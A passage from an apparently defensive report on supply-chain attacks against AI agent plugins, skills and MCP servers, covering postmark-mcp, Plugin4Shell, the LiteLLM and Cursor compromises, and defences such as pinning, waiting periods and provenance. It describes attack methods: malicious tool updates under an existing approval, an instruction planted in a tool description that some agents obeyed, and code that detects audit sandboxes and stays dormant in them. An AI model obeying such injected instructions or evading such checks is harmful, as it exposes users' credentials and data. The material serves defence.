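Of the 1,555 skills with a vulnerable dependency, only 47 (3.0%) let text from the agent reach the vulnerable function. Li and colleagues tried to exploit 14 dependency flaws in their sandbox, and none of the attempts worked. A skill author might reasonably conclude that dependency alerts are a waste of time.

In *Turn Dependabot Off*, Valsorda, a former head of the Go programming language's security team, makes a similar case about ordinary software. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for reporting and updating vulnerable dependencies, opened thousands of update requests in unaffected projects after he fixed a flaw in a function that almost nobody uses. Developers who receive many such alerts start to treat a real vulnerability as a routine update, when it may require them to replace secrets and warn users. Valsorda recommends a scanner that reports a flaw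 only if the program can reach the vulnerable function.

The figures from ClawHub largely support this. The team found 21,012 pairs of a skill and a known flaw. In three quarters of them, the skill never loads the affected package when it runs, because the package is a development tool, part of a test, or unused. Most of the 47 reachable cases are minor. Fifteen involve a leak that occurs only if the user has a particular file of stored logins, and others only crash or hang the script. Five involve the flaws that matter most in an agent, such as those that let an attacker run code.

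The 3.0% counts only flaws that an attacker can trigger through the agent's input, though. One of the 14 sandbox cases had a reachable flaw in a web server library, but it did not count because exploiting it would take an outside connection, which remote MCP servers routinely accept. The scan also could not check the 69.6% of npm skills that have no lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies.

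The figure also depends on people reading the code, and automated tools may be much less reliable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested an automated analysis by running the programs it had analysed. Of the functions it had marked as unreachable, 113 of 123 ran in one program and 19 of 24 ran in the other. The researchers chose programs on which the analysis disagreed with a hand-made map of the code, so the usual error rate may be lower. Still, all five security warnings the analysis had dismissed were in code that ran.

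Many alerts also lack the information such a tool needs. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) notes that most advisories do not name the vulnerable function in machine-readable form. Go's vulnerability database does, and an automated check of 12 Go projects cut the number of reported flaws from 121 to 31. Valsorda's advice is therefore easiest to follow in Go, but most skills that include code use Python, shell or JavaScript.

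Most importantly, the 3.0% does not cover poisoned releases (malicious versions published under a trusted package's name), because Li and colleagues excluded advisories about them. Malicious code can run whether or not the skill calls any of the package's functions, as in the `agent-framework` case.

An alert about a poisoned release therefore needs immediate action. For ordinary flaws, marketplaces and authors can drop alerts about packages that a skill never loads and fix mistakes in the skill's own code first. That leaves a much shorter list, which a person can check.

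### Packages that arrive through other skills

To act on an alert, a team has to know which of its plugins use the affected package. This is hard with skills because they often mention their dependencies only in prose. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,434,046 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 1.64 million in June 2026, almost ten times as many as in February. Of the skills analysed, 36.6% depended directly on a package, another skill or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring such dependencies.

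A skill's name does not reliably identify it, because 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other. Almost all of the shared names belong to skills with different contents, so an instruction to use a skill by name can lead to the wrong one.

Skills also bring in the dependencies of the skills they refer to. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declares no packages but picks up 1,754 through the three other skills it refers to. Across the whole collection, 71.87% of the links between skills and npm packages run through another skill, as do 73.33% of the links to PyPI packages. The popular npm package axios, which attackers have poisoned in the past, is linked to 3,413 skills. Of these, 98% get it only indirectly, so someone who read only those skills' own files would not see it.

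A small share of skills with very long chains accounts for much of the total, and the median skill gains no packages this way. These figures describe possible exposure, since an agent may never open a linked skill or install its packages. But an agent can also install software that no dependency list mentions. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills have risky installation instructions in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script and immediately running it, compared with 40 that have them in an installation script.

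### A bill of materials and a lock file for skills

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything a program depends on. Existing tools build one mainly from package lists, so they miss most of what a skill uses. Jia and colleagues wrote a tool that produces a bill of materials for skills, called a SkillBOM. It searches the skill's header, instructions and scripts for possible dependencies, and uses the surrounding text to separate real requirements from examples. It then repeats the process for every skill it finds, looks up the packages' own dependencies, and stops when it reaches a skill it has already seen. The SkillBOM gives each skill a unique identifier, so skills with the same name can be told apart, and existing bill-of-materials tools can read it.

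On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the tool scored 0.93 out of 1 for finding packages, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false entries. The best existing tool scored 0.58, and no existing bill-of-materials tool looked for skills or services. A team that has a SkillBOM for each of its skills can search them when it hears of a poisoned package and find every skill that might bring it in. The researchers used their SkillBOMs to find copies of a known malicious skill in a repository where other skills could depend on it.

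A bill of materials lists what a skill depends on, and a lock file would let someone else install exactly the same things. For each dependency, Jia and colleagues would have skill authors record:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Installing the same release that the author used |
| Source repository | Telling apart skills that share a name |
| Path within the repository | Finding the right skill among several in one repository |
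| Whether it is optional | Leaving out parts that the user's task does not need |

Only 20% of skills state a version, so a lock file would need another way to identify the rest, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files). Outside services, the most common kind of direct dependency, are used by 22% of skills. They are harder to lock because the operator can change what runs at the address the lock file records.

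## When a trusted plugin changes: pinning, waiting periods and provenance

A lock file records what a user installed on a given day, but most plugin users don't have one. They approve a plugin once, and the host or its package manager later fetches newer versions under the same name and with the same permissions. An attacker can therefore publish a harmless plugin, wait for people to install it, and add malicious code in an update.

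### An email plugin that changed by one line

`postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. An independent developer had published it under Postmark's name. It worked as described until version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, which added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's address. The security company Koi reported this on 25 September, and the developer deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept blind-copying emails until the machines' owners removed them.

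Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were victims, assuming that one download in five led to real use. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day also assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because one build machine can fetch the same package many times and security scanners fetch it too.

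An egress allowlist would not have stopped the copying, because the server needed access to Postmark to do its job and the copies also left through Postmark. A broker that added the Postmark key to any request for the right host would also have let them through. A rule that compared each message's recipients with the ones the user had approved would have blocked them. Anyone who read a diff of the two versions would have seen the line that caused the copying.

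The attackers behind the cloned skills that Zenity found in 2026 followed the same sequence. An attacker can also skip building trust by taking over a plugin that already has users. The security company AIR reports that 925 skills were hijacked from their maintainers while in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

### The same approval for different code

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested how agents treat an update to a tool they already trust. They wrote a small tool that tidies Markdown text and connected it to seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The first version only tidied text. The second tidied it equally well, but during the same call it also did one of three things: sent a fake credential file to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. The tool's name, description and arguments stayed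 the same, so nothing visible to the model changed.

The researchers added a check in which a Cisco scanner with a language model read the tool's code before first use. The check stopped the malicious version in all 105 rounds when they submitted it at the start. When they submitted the harmless version first and switched afterwards, the extra action succeeded in nearly all of 2,100 tasks, and the user still received the tidied text in 99.6% of them. Across all tests, including those on other models and tools, the average success rate was 97.6% for the attacks and 95.9% for the users' tasks. Many of the failures were unrelated to security. For example, a tool for CSV data sometimes received badly formatted input from the model and stopped before completing either the attack or the user's task.

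For comparison, the team put the attack into the tool's description, as an instruction to make a second call. Unlike malicious code inside the tool, this attack works only if the model follows the instruction. It succeeded in only 20.2% of tasks, and the rate depended heavily on the host. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both used the same model.

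The researchers switched the versions themselves, and their test program approved every call that a host asked a person to confirm. They therefore measured what a malicious update can do once a host has adopted it, not how often hosts adopt one. The attacks also depended on the tool having access to files and services that a text tidier doesn't need, and a sandbox could have blocked that access.

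### Three ways to check an update

Kan and colleagues then tried to catch the malicious updates before they ran.

One method accepted an update only if its file closely resembled the approved one, using a hash that gives similar files similar values. The researchers compared the three attacks with 40 honest updates, half of them small edits and half new features. A limit strict enough to block all three attacks also blocked 22 of the honest updates, including every new feature. A limit loose enough to let in every honest update blocked only one attack. Smaller attacks were even harder to catch. The researchers made a malicious change to GitHub's own MCP server that scored a distance of 3, within the range of 1 to 14 for most files that changed between two real releases. The amount of changed code is a poor guide to what the change does, as the single line in `postmark-mcp` also showed.

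Another method was to have the Cisco scanner read each update as well as the first version. When it could read the code, it rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates and let all 100 honest ones through. The team then disguised the same updates with PyArmor, a commercial product that makes Python code unreadable to protect it from copying. The scanner then rejected only 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85% of tasks. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, also tested, rejected all three disguised attacks and all 20 disguised honest updates because it could not read them. Rejecting unreadable code is probably the better rule for a marketplace, since few open-source plugin developers have a reason to hide their code and a reviewer can't vouch for code that nobody can read.

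The last method was to run the update in a sandbox and watch its behaviour. This raised an alert in all 30 runs of malicious tools and none of the 30 runs of harmless ones, and the disguise made no difference. It missed code that waited for a condition. One variant detected a technical difference between the test sandbox and an ordinary machine, did nothing harmful in the sandbox, and attacked afterwards. An audit took about 113 seconds and 0.7 cents in model fees, against 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for reading the code. The paper lists this cost as a limitation, but it is small for one user, since auditing 20 plugins a week would cost about 14 cents. It is harder to choose test conditions that a determined attacker can't recognise.

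Reading an update and running it catch different problems, so it makes sense to do both. The paper concludes that approval should apply only to the exact code someone examined, and that any change should cancel the approval.

### Pinning a version and pinning its contents

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash so that it can't change unnoticed. A user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line.

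A version pin relies on the registry to keep the version number attached to the same files. npm and PyPI don't let publishers replace files they have already released, but the owner of a Git repository can move a tag such as `v1.2` to different code. With a hash pin, the installer computes the hash of the download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, so this check doesn't depend on the publisher.

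Either kind of pin covers only what it names. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at the security company Corelight that was configured to run one exact release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP software development kit itself. The launcher, uvx, installed the right release but ignored the project's lock file, so it chose dependency versions again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. The servers on that workstation could reach the company's firewall and ten other management systems.

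Corelight examined 35 MCP servers and found that 23 of them, if installed as recommended, would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. It took the servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, so the share among all MCP servers may differ.

The company then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, turning off update checks, and starting the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of packages never changed.

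A frozen server also keeps its flaws. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the study, checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected ones the next morning. Someone has to do this for every frozen plugin, or its libraries will gradually become outdated, as they already are in many skills.

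A pin also doesn't cover the outside pages a skill links to. Constantin reports that AIR's fake skill relied on such a page, so AIR could change what agents read without changing the skill's hash. A reviewer should treat a link the agent must follow as part of the skill, and either copy the linked text into the pinned files or reject the skill.

### Plugin4Shell, a pin without a check

Many marketplaces pin plugins for their users. A reviewer examines the code at one Git commit, which is a snapshot of a whole repository, and the marketplace lists the commit's 40-character hash. The agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

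On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git lets a branch have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and can choose the branch when a branch and a commit match the same name. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the agent install other code while still reporting the reviewed commit. Gemini CLI had a related mistake in a different step, with the same result.

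The remedy is for the agent to check which commit is on the disk after the download and stop unless it matches the pin.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and that each update repeated the same unchecked step. When a marketplace approved a newer commit of a plugin, the swapped code could reach everyone who had already installed it. Users who installed only reviewed and pinned plugins were also exposed.

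AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four agents, and told the companies in June. Their responses as of mid-September 2026 differed:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it; Google advises users to move to Antigravity |

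IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's explanation for Copilot, that GitHub does not allow branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow such names, so Copilot users are safer with plugins hosted on GitHub. Hosting on GitHub doesn't help Gemini CLI users, whose agent has the other mistake. Antigravity avoids the flaw because it has no plugin pins of this kind, so it needs another way to protect users from plugins that change after review.

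AIR had a commercial interest in the attention because it sells a plugin marketplace and filter, which it says the flaw did not affect. The vendors' patches confirm that the flaw was real, but they don't solve the wider problem. Kan and colleagues tested versions of Claude Code and Codex released after the fixes, and both still ran the malicious update under the old approval. A correct pin guarantees that users get the code someone chose, but it can't help if the next version someone chooses is malicious.

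### Servers that run somewhere else

A user can't pin a remote MCP server, because the operator can change its code at any time.

A host can still record a server's tool descriptions when the user approves the server, and ask for approval again if they change. This would catch an operator who adds a malicious instruction to a description, but not an attack like the one Kan and colleagues tested, in which only the code changes.

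If the server's code is public, a company can run its own copy and pin that. Otherwise, the company has to limit what the server receives. A token with a narrow scope helps, but the server also receives whatever the agent sends it. An email service that turned malicious could read every message that passed through it, regardless of its token's scope.

### How long to wait before updating

Pinned plugins eventually need updates, and the simplest protection against a malicious release is to wait before installing any new version. Some package managers can refuse releases younger than a chosen age, including pnpm for JavaScript and uv for Python, which includes the uvx launcher that Corelight used. If someone finds the malicious code and the registry removes the release during the waiting period, these users never install it.

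The right waiting period depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. The two malicious versions of `agent-framework` stayed online for 31 minutes and about 8 minutes. A poisoned release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI models, stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes, and one at Cursor lasted 11 hours. The malicious `postmark-mcp` went unnoticed for about 8 days.

Corelight's workstation rebuilt a server's environment about once every two days. The table assumes a machine that rebuilds at that rate, at a random time of day, and takes the newest release each time.

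| Poisoned release | Time available | Chance of installing it without a wait | With a one-day wait | With a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework`, two versions | 31 and about 8 minutes | 1.1% and 0.3% | None | None |
| LiteLLM on PyPI | 104 minutes | 3.6% | None | None |
| Cursor | 11 hours | 23% | None | None |
| `postmark-mcp` | About 8 days | Certain | Certain | Possible for about a day |

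The chance looks small for a single machine but adds up across a company. If 500 laptops rebuilt their environments at this rate, about 18 would have installed the LiteLLM release during its 104 minutes. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected all 500.

A one-day waiting period would not have stopped the `postmark-mcp` attack, and a seven-day period would have ended shortly before Koi's report. Two weeks would have been enough. Some attacks go undetected for much longer. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a Linux compression library, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor in 2024. The releases with the backdoor were public for about five weeks before an engineer noticed. In 2018, an attacker became a maintainer of the npm package `event-stream` and added code that stole cryptocurrency, which went unnoticed for more than two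 months. The table also omits malicious releases that nobody has found yet, so it makes waiting look more effective than it is.

A plausible explanation for the split between minutes and weeks is that hijacking a popular package causes a sudden change in a project that many people and scanners watch, and code that collects every credential on a machine is easy to recognise. A developer who adds one line to their own small package attracts little attention. Many plugins are small packages like this, so waiting probably protects better against hijacked versions of a plugin's well-known libraries than against malicious changes by the plugin's own author.

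Waiting also delays security fixes. Maintainers in Shi and colleagues' study took 37 days on average to fix a flaw in an MCP server, and a week's wait would add about a fifth to that. The extra days can be more dangerous than the earlier ones, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. An update tool can skip the wait for urgent fixes, but it should not rely on the publisher's word, since an attacker can call a poisoned release a security update. It is better to require that an independent vulnerability database list the flaw and name the new version as the fix. Lagermann's nightly check would work well alongside a wait of a week or two for all other updates.

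Waiting periods can help even if everyone adopts them, because victims usually aren't the ones who discover that a release is malicious. Automated scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, without installing it on anyone's real machine, and the results of Kan and colleagues suggest that they would catch most malicious code that isn't disguised. The common objection that nobody would discover an attack until the waiting period ended applies more to code that hides from tests and acts only in ordinary use. If everyone waited seven days, such an attack would begin on day eight.

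A company can reduce this problem by installing new releases immediately on a few machines that look like ordinary workstations but hold only fake credentials, and monitoring where those credentials are sent. Marketplaces are best placed to do this for everyone. The waiting period then gives the people examining a release time to finish before anyone relies on their findings.

Users also need to check that the waiting period applies to their plugins. A waiting period set in pnpm or uv covers packages that those programs install, but not plugins that Claude Code or Codex updates automatically from a marketplace.

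### What a signature and a build record prove

Waiting gives others time to examine a release. Signing and provenance answer a different question, which is where the release came from.

A digital signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone holding a certain private key signed it, so it can be trusted only if the key is kept safe. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer proves an identity, such as an email account or a particular build job, and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so a project's owner can look for signatures they did not make.

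A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build system used to produce a piece of software. It might show that GitHub's build service made version 2.3 of a weather plugin from a certain commit in the publisher's repository. A host configured to expect that repository can refuse a file that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen registry password.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation that grades how far a user can trust such records. It has four levels for builds:

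| Build level | What the framework requires | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Upload any file |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Interfere with the build while it runs |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Change what goes into the build |

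The last cell matters most for hijacked projects. Kan and colleagues write that hashes and attestations certify "which code runs, never what it does". Suppose an attacker takes over the weather plugin's maintainer account and adds malicious code to the repository. The official build service compiles the new version from the official repository and signs a truthful record of the build. The record meets level 3, and every check succeeds. The result is the same if the attacker changes the build instructions or poisons a library that the build downloads. Malicious code running inside a build job can also request the job's identity token, as the code in `agent-framework` did, and some registries accept that token as permission to publish.

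The user also has to specify whose provenance records to accept. Postmark had no part in `postmark-mcp`, so a rule that accepted only packages built from Postmark's repository would have rejected every version, including the clean ones. A rule that accepted any valid record would have accepted them all, because the developer could have built the package properly from their own repository.

Provenance is still useful after a hijacking because it identifies the commit that produced the bad release. This gives investigators a place to start and helps them find other releases built from the same source. Preventing a hijacking requires controls on the source code and on publishing. Version 1.2 of SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to review each change. A project can also publish from a job that installs nothing new and waits for a maintainer's approval.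 These measures make it harder for an attacker with one stolen account to reach all of a plugin's users, but they do little against a dishonest author who works alone.

### Signed tool definitions and sealed skills

ETDI, a 2025 proposal cited by Kan and colleagues, would bring these guarantees into the agent itself. MCP tools would carry signed definitions and version numbers, so a host could detect when a definition differed from the one the user approved. This would help against an operator who rewrites a description after approval, but judging by Kan and colleagues' test, that is the weaker attack. In the stronger one, the definition never changed, so its signature would have remained valid.

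*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGIL, a system that seals the whole skill. A developer submits a skill to a committee of auditors, who each put down a deposit they can lose for a bad vote. If the committee approves the skill, SIGIL stores it, or its hash, with the audit report and a list of permissions in a tamper-evident registry. When an agent needs the skill, a loader checks it against that record and applies the permissions before any of its text reaches the model. Each new version needs a new audit.

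The researchers tested SIGIL on 1,079 skills from real marketplaces. They report 95.1% on attacks in which a publisher changes a skill after approval, and 100% on attacks that alter a copy on the user's machine. The checks add little delay, since querying the registry took between 52 and 158 milliseconds, depending on the database or blockchain behind it, and the local check took less than half a millisecond.

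Adoption is a bigger limitation, because the protection depends on the AI provider building the loader into its product as the only way to load a skill. Plugin4Shell shows that a check of this kind is only as reliable as the host's code for it. The design also assumes that most of the auditors, weighted by reputation, are honest and would recognise a malicious skill. If they misjudged one, the seal would preserve the malicious version. And since the seal covers the skill's own content, a web page that the skill links to could still change after the audit.

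A company can get most of the benefit without a committee or a blockchain. It can copy each plugin it has reviewed, with the plugin's dependencies, into a repository that only a few people can change, and set its agents to install only from there. Updates then reach employees only after a reviewer has read the difference between the old version and the new one, which for `postmark-mcp` was a single line.

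## How stolen credentials and poisoned releases feed each other

To poison a trusted plugin, an attacker usually needs a credential that can publish it, and can steal one by poisoning something the publisher installs. Suppose the maintainer of a weather plugin tests each release on a build machine, and an attacker has added malicious code to one of the testing tools. The code copies the maintainer's publishing token. The attacker uses the token to release a poisoned weather plugin, which copies the credentials of everyone who installs it. Some of those people publish plugins too, so the attacker can use their tokens to poison more plugins.

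Attackers repeated this cycle several times in 2026. In three of the cases below, the victim had already noticed a leak and started replacing credentials, but missed one that mattered.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source program that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of projects run it automatically in their builds. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs to read environment variables, configuration files and the build machine's memory, so a poisoned scanner can collect secrets with its normal access. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured build workflow in Trivy's project and stole an access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete.

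According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version of the scanner Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build process installed Trivy automatically, so the scanner could read the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March, TeamPCP used those tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Wiz's *litellm supply chain attack* (2026) notes that PyPI's advisory also gives a token exposed through Trivy as the root cause.

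Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway to several AI providers, so one installation may hold keys for all of them. The malicious code also collected SSH keys, cloud tokens and `.env` files. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, one of the two versions ran its code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put the first upload at 10:39 UTC and the exposure at about 40 minutes. Wiz puts the upload at about 8:30 and the quarantine at 11:25, almost three hours later. The two accounts nearly agree on when the exposure ended, so a team checking whether it installed a bad version should search from the earlier start time.

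The security company Hudson Rock later obtained 153 GB of data stolen in the attack, made up of 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset. CloudSEK stresses that its figure measures exposure, since a leaked key doesn't prove that anyone used it to break in.

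LiteLLM's *Security Update* (March 2026) reports that its official Docker image was unaffected because the build pinned its dependencies. Pinning Trivy to a reviewed version would probably have protected LiteLLM too, because its build would not have fetched the poisoned scanner.

TeamPCP attacked other projects besides these two. Endor Labs, a security company cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*, thinks the group used stolen credentials to move from one project to the next. By late March its campaign had reached GitHub Actions, Docker Hub, npm, PyPI and Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors.

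### LiteLLM's second compromise, October 2026

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, after March the project moved releases to a private repository, signed its container images and adopted trusted publishing, which lets a registry accept a build job's identity instead of a stored token. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. These changes removed the kind of token that TeamPCP had stolen, so the next attacker had to publish through LiteLLM's own pipeline.

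LiteLLM says that on 21 October its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company posted an explanation that day, while still investigating, and replaced it with a root-cause analysis on 23 October. It now warns that some of what it first believed was inaccurate or incomplete. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports the initial explanation, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports the root-cause analysis.

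| Question | What LiteLLM believed on 21 October | What it found by 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | Probably through a recently patched flaw in an internal deployment of LiteLLM | With a master key that the company had published by mistake in May and never revoked |
| Where did the first GitHub token come from? | The logs of that deployment | An experimental platform for running AI agents |
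| Where did the other tokens come from? | The same logs | Build workflows that the attacker had changed to hand over their secrets |

The chain in the final account began on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system that runs coding agents. The team noticed the file, removed it and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But the company wrote that "key revocation did not occur for the master key", and it still worked 136 days later.

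The platform's agents needed to open pull requests, so whoever set up the platform gave it the organisation owner's unrestricted personal GitHub token. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to extract that token and gained control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then added commits that started build workflows designed to send out secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

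A broker might have kept the owner's token out of the platform, but an attacker with the master key could still have told the agents to use it. Giving the agents their own account, with permission only to open pull requests in the repositories they worked on, would have limited the attacker more. The attacker could then have proposed malicious changes, but someone would have had to accept them.

Earlier that week, the team had relaxed its one remaining safeguard against a malicious release so that it could send customers daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could now trigger and approve a release between them. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Requiring two people helps only if an attacker can't act as both of them from one computer, for example because approval requires a physical security key or a particular device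 instead of a token that can be copied.

The malicious release had a valid signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it. However, the container image's build records named the source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. Checking only that the image was signed would not have caught this, but a tool that compared the repository name with the expected one could have rejected the image. Reading the official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub would not have revealed the malware, which was only in the published packages.

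The package was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and several container tags, including `latest`, delivered the malicious image for 154 minutes. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. The security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes. Downloads of the bad version were about a fifth of that number, which suggests that most systems requested an older version. This is a rough estimate because traffic varies over the day.

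The malware searched for login files for Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, along with cloud credentials, SSH keys and saved browser logins. It also queried the database where LiteLLM stores keys for AI providers. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins gave access to.

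The company's first explanation still contains a useful warning. LiteLLM had observed that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. A gateway that logs responses without redacting the token will store it. In March, LiteLLM had fixed a similar problem, a logging fault that could write API keys from request headers into usage logs and traces. Neither observation shows that anyone stole credentials this way.

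### Cursor and the false Claude Code extension

Cursor's breach began at one of its suppliers. Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and was among the platforms attacked in October 2026. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* both summarise Cursor's incident report, and their accounts agree on the sequence:

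1. **A supplier's key.** Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage folder that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key. It allowed only reading, which was enough for the attacker to copy the folder.
2. **Old agent sessions.** The folder held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some records contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
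3. **Internal tools.** Those credentials opened several online services that Cursor uses. The attacker took archived code, some customer support data, usage figures, summaries of agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. **A marketplace credential.** The attacker also obtained an internal credential that could place files in Cursor's extension marketplace.
5. **A poisoned release.** On 29 October, the attacker used it to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, labelled 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, into the marketplace's cache. Users received them as an ordinary update.

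Cursor's monitoring detected the attacker before the last step. The company revoked the Fireworks key, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. But the attacker already had the marketplace credential, which still worked.

Cursor says the copied sessions came from fewer than 0.05% of its users, and the credentials in them affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The harm was far larger than either figure suggests, because a few of the credentials gave access to Cursor's own systems. Since most of the sessions dated from 2025, at least one of these credentials had probably been valid for ten months or more. If all of them had expired after 90 days, most would have been useless by October.

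The reports also differ on how many people the extension harmed. Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* reports that 5,000 users had already been affected, but it quotes Cursor as saying "at most 5,000 users". The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many received the extension, and fewer will have ended up with a working backdoor. The code collected details such as the computer's name and public address, then tried to install an SSH key that would let the attacker log in remotely. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that an essential step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. It also gives the times, 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a span of 11 hours and 8 minutes.

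Anthropic's own extension was unaffected, as was Open VSX. Users couldn't easily tell that their copy had been tampered with, because it had the right name and came from their usual marketplace. If Cursor's editor had required a signature that only Anthropic could make, it would have rejected the copy.

Stolen publishing credentials were already a known danger for extensions. In *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, Barbero (2025) reports that Wiz found publishing tokens, some of them for Open VSX accounts, that developers had accidentally left in public repositories.

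### Worms that repeat the loop automatically

In the Trivy, LiteLLM and Cursor attacks, a person probably chose each next target. A worm, by contrast, copies itself to new victims without anyone directing it. CISA described how the first Shai-Hulud worm did this on npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the developer, added itself to their other packages and published new versions. It compromised more than 500 packages. GitGuardian's figures on secrets held by build machines come from the worm's second version.

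Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on how many new packages each poisoned package infects. That number is the product of three others: the number of machines that install the package before its removal, the share of those machines that hold a publishing token, and the number of packages each token can publish. If 200 machines install the package, 2% of them hold a token, and each token can publish five packages, then each poisoned package leads to 200 × 0.02 × 5 = 20 more, and those lead to 400.

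These numbers are invented, but they show how incomplete defences can together end an outbreak. If 95% of the machines wait a day before they install new releases, and the registry removes the package within that day, only ten machines install it. Each poisoned package then leads to one more on average, and the worm barely keeps spreading. If developers also replace tokens that can publish five packages with tokens that can publish only one, the average falls to 0.2 and the outbreak soon ends. A registry that requires a person to confirm each release with a physical key would stop the worm at the publishing step, however many machines it had infected.

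A smaller relative, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared on 11 May 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) from that month, citing the security company Aikido, reports that the attack published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends its requests to Mistral directly and does not install the library. The malicious code in the Mistral library ran only when a program loaded the library, whereas the code in LiteLLM's October release ran whenever Python started.

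Mini Shai-Hulud also obtained valid provenance attestations for poisoned packages, so, as with LiteLLM's signed October release, a valid record did not mean the code was safe.

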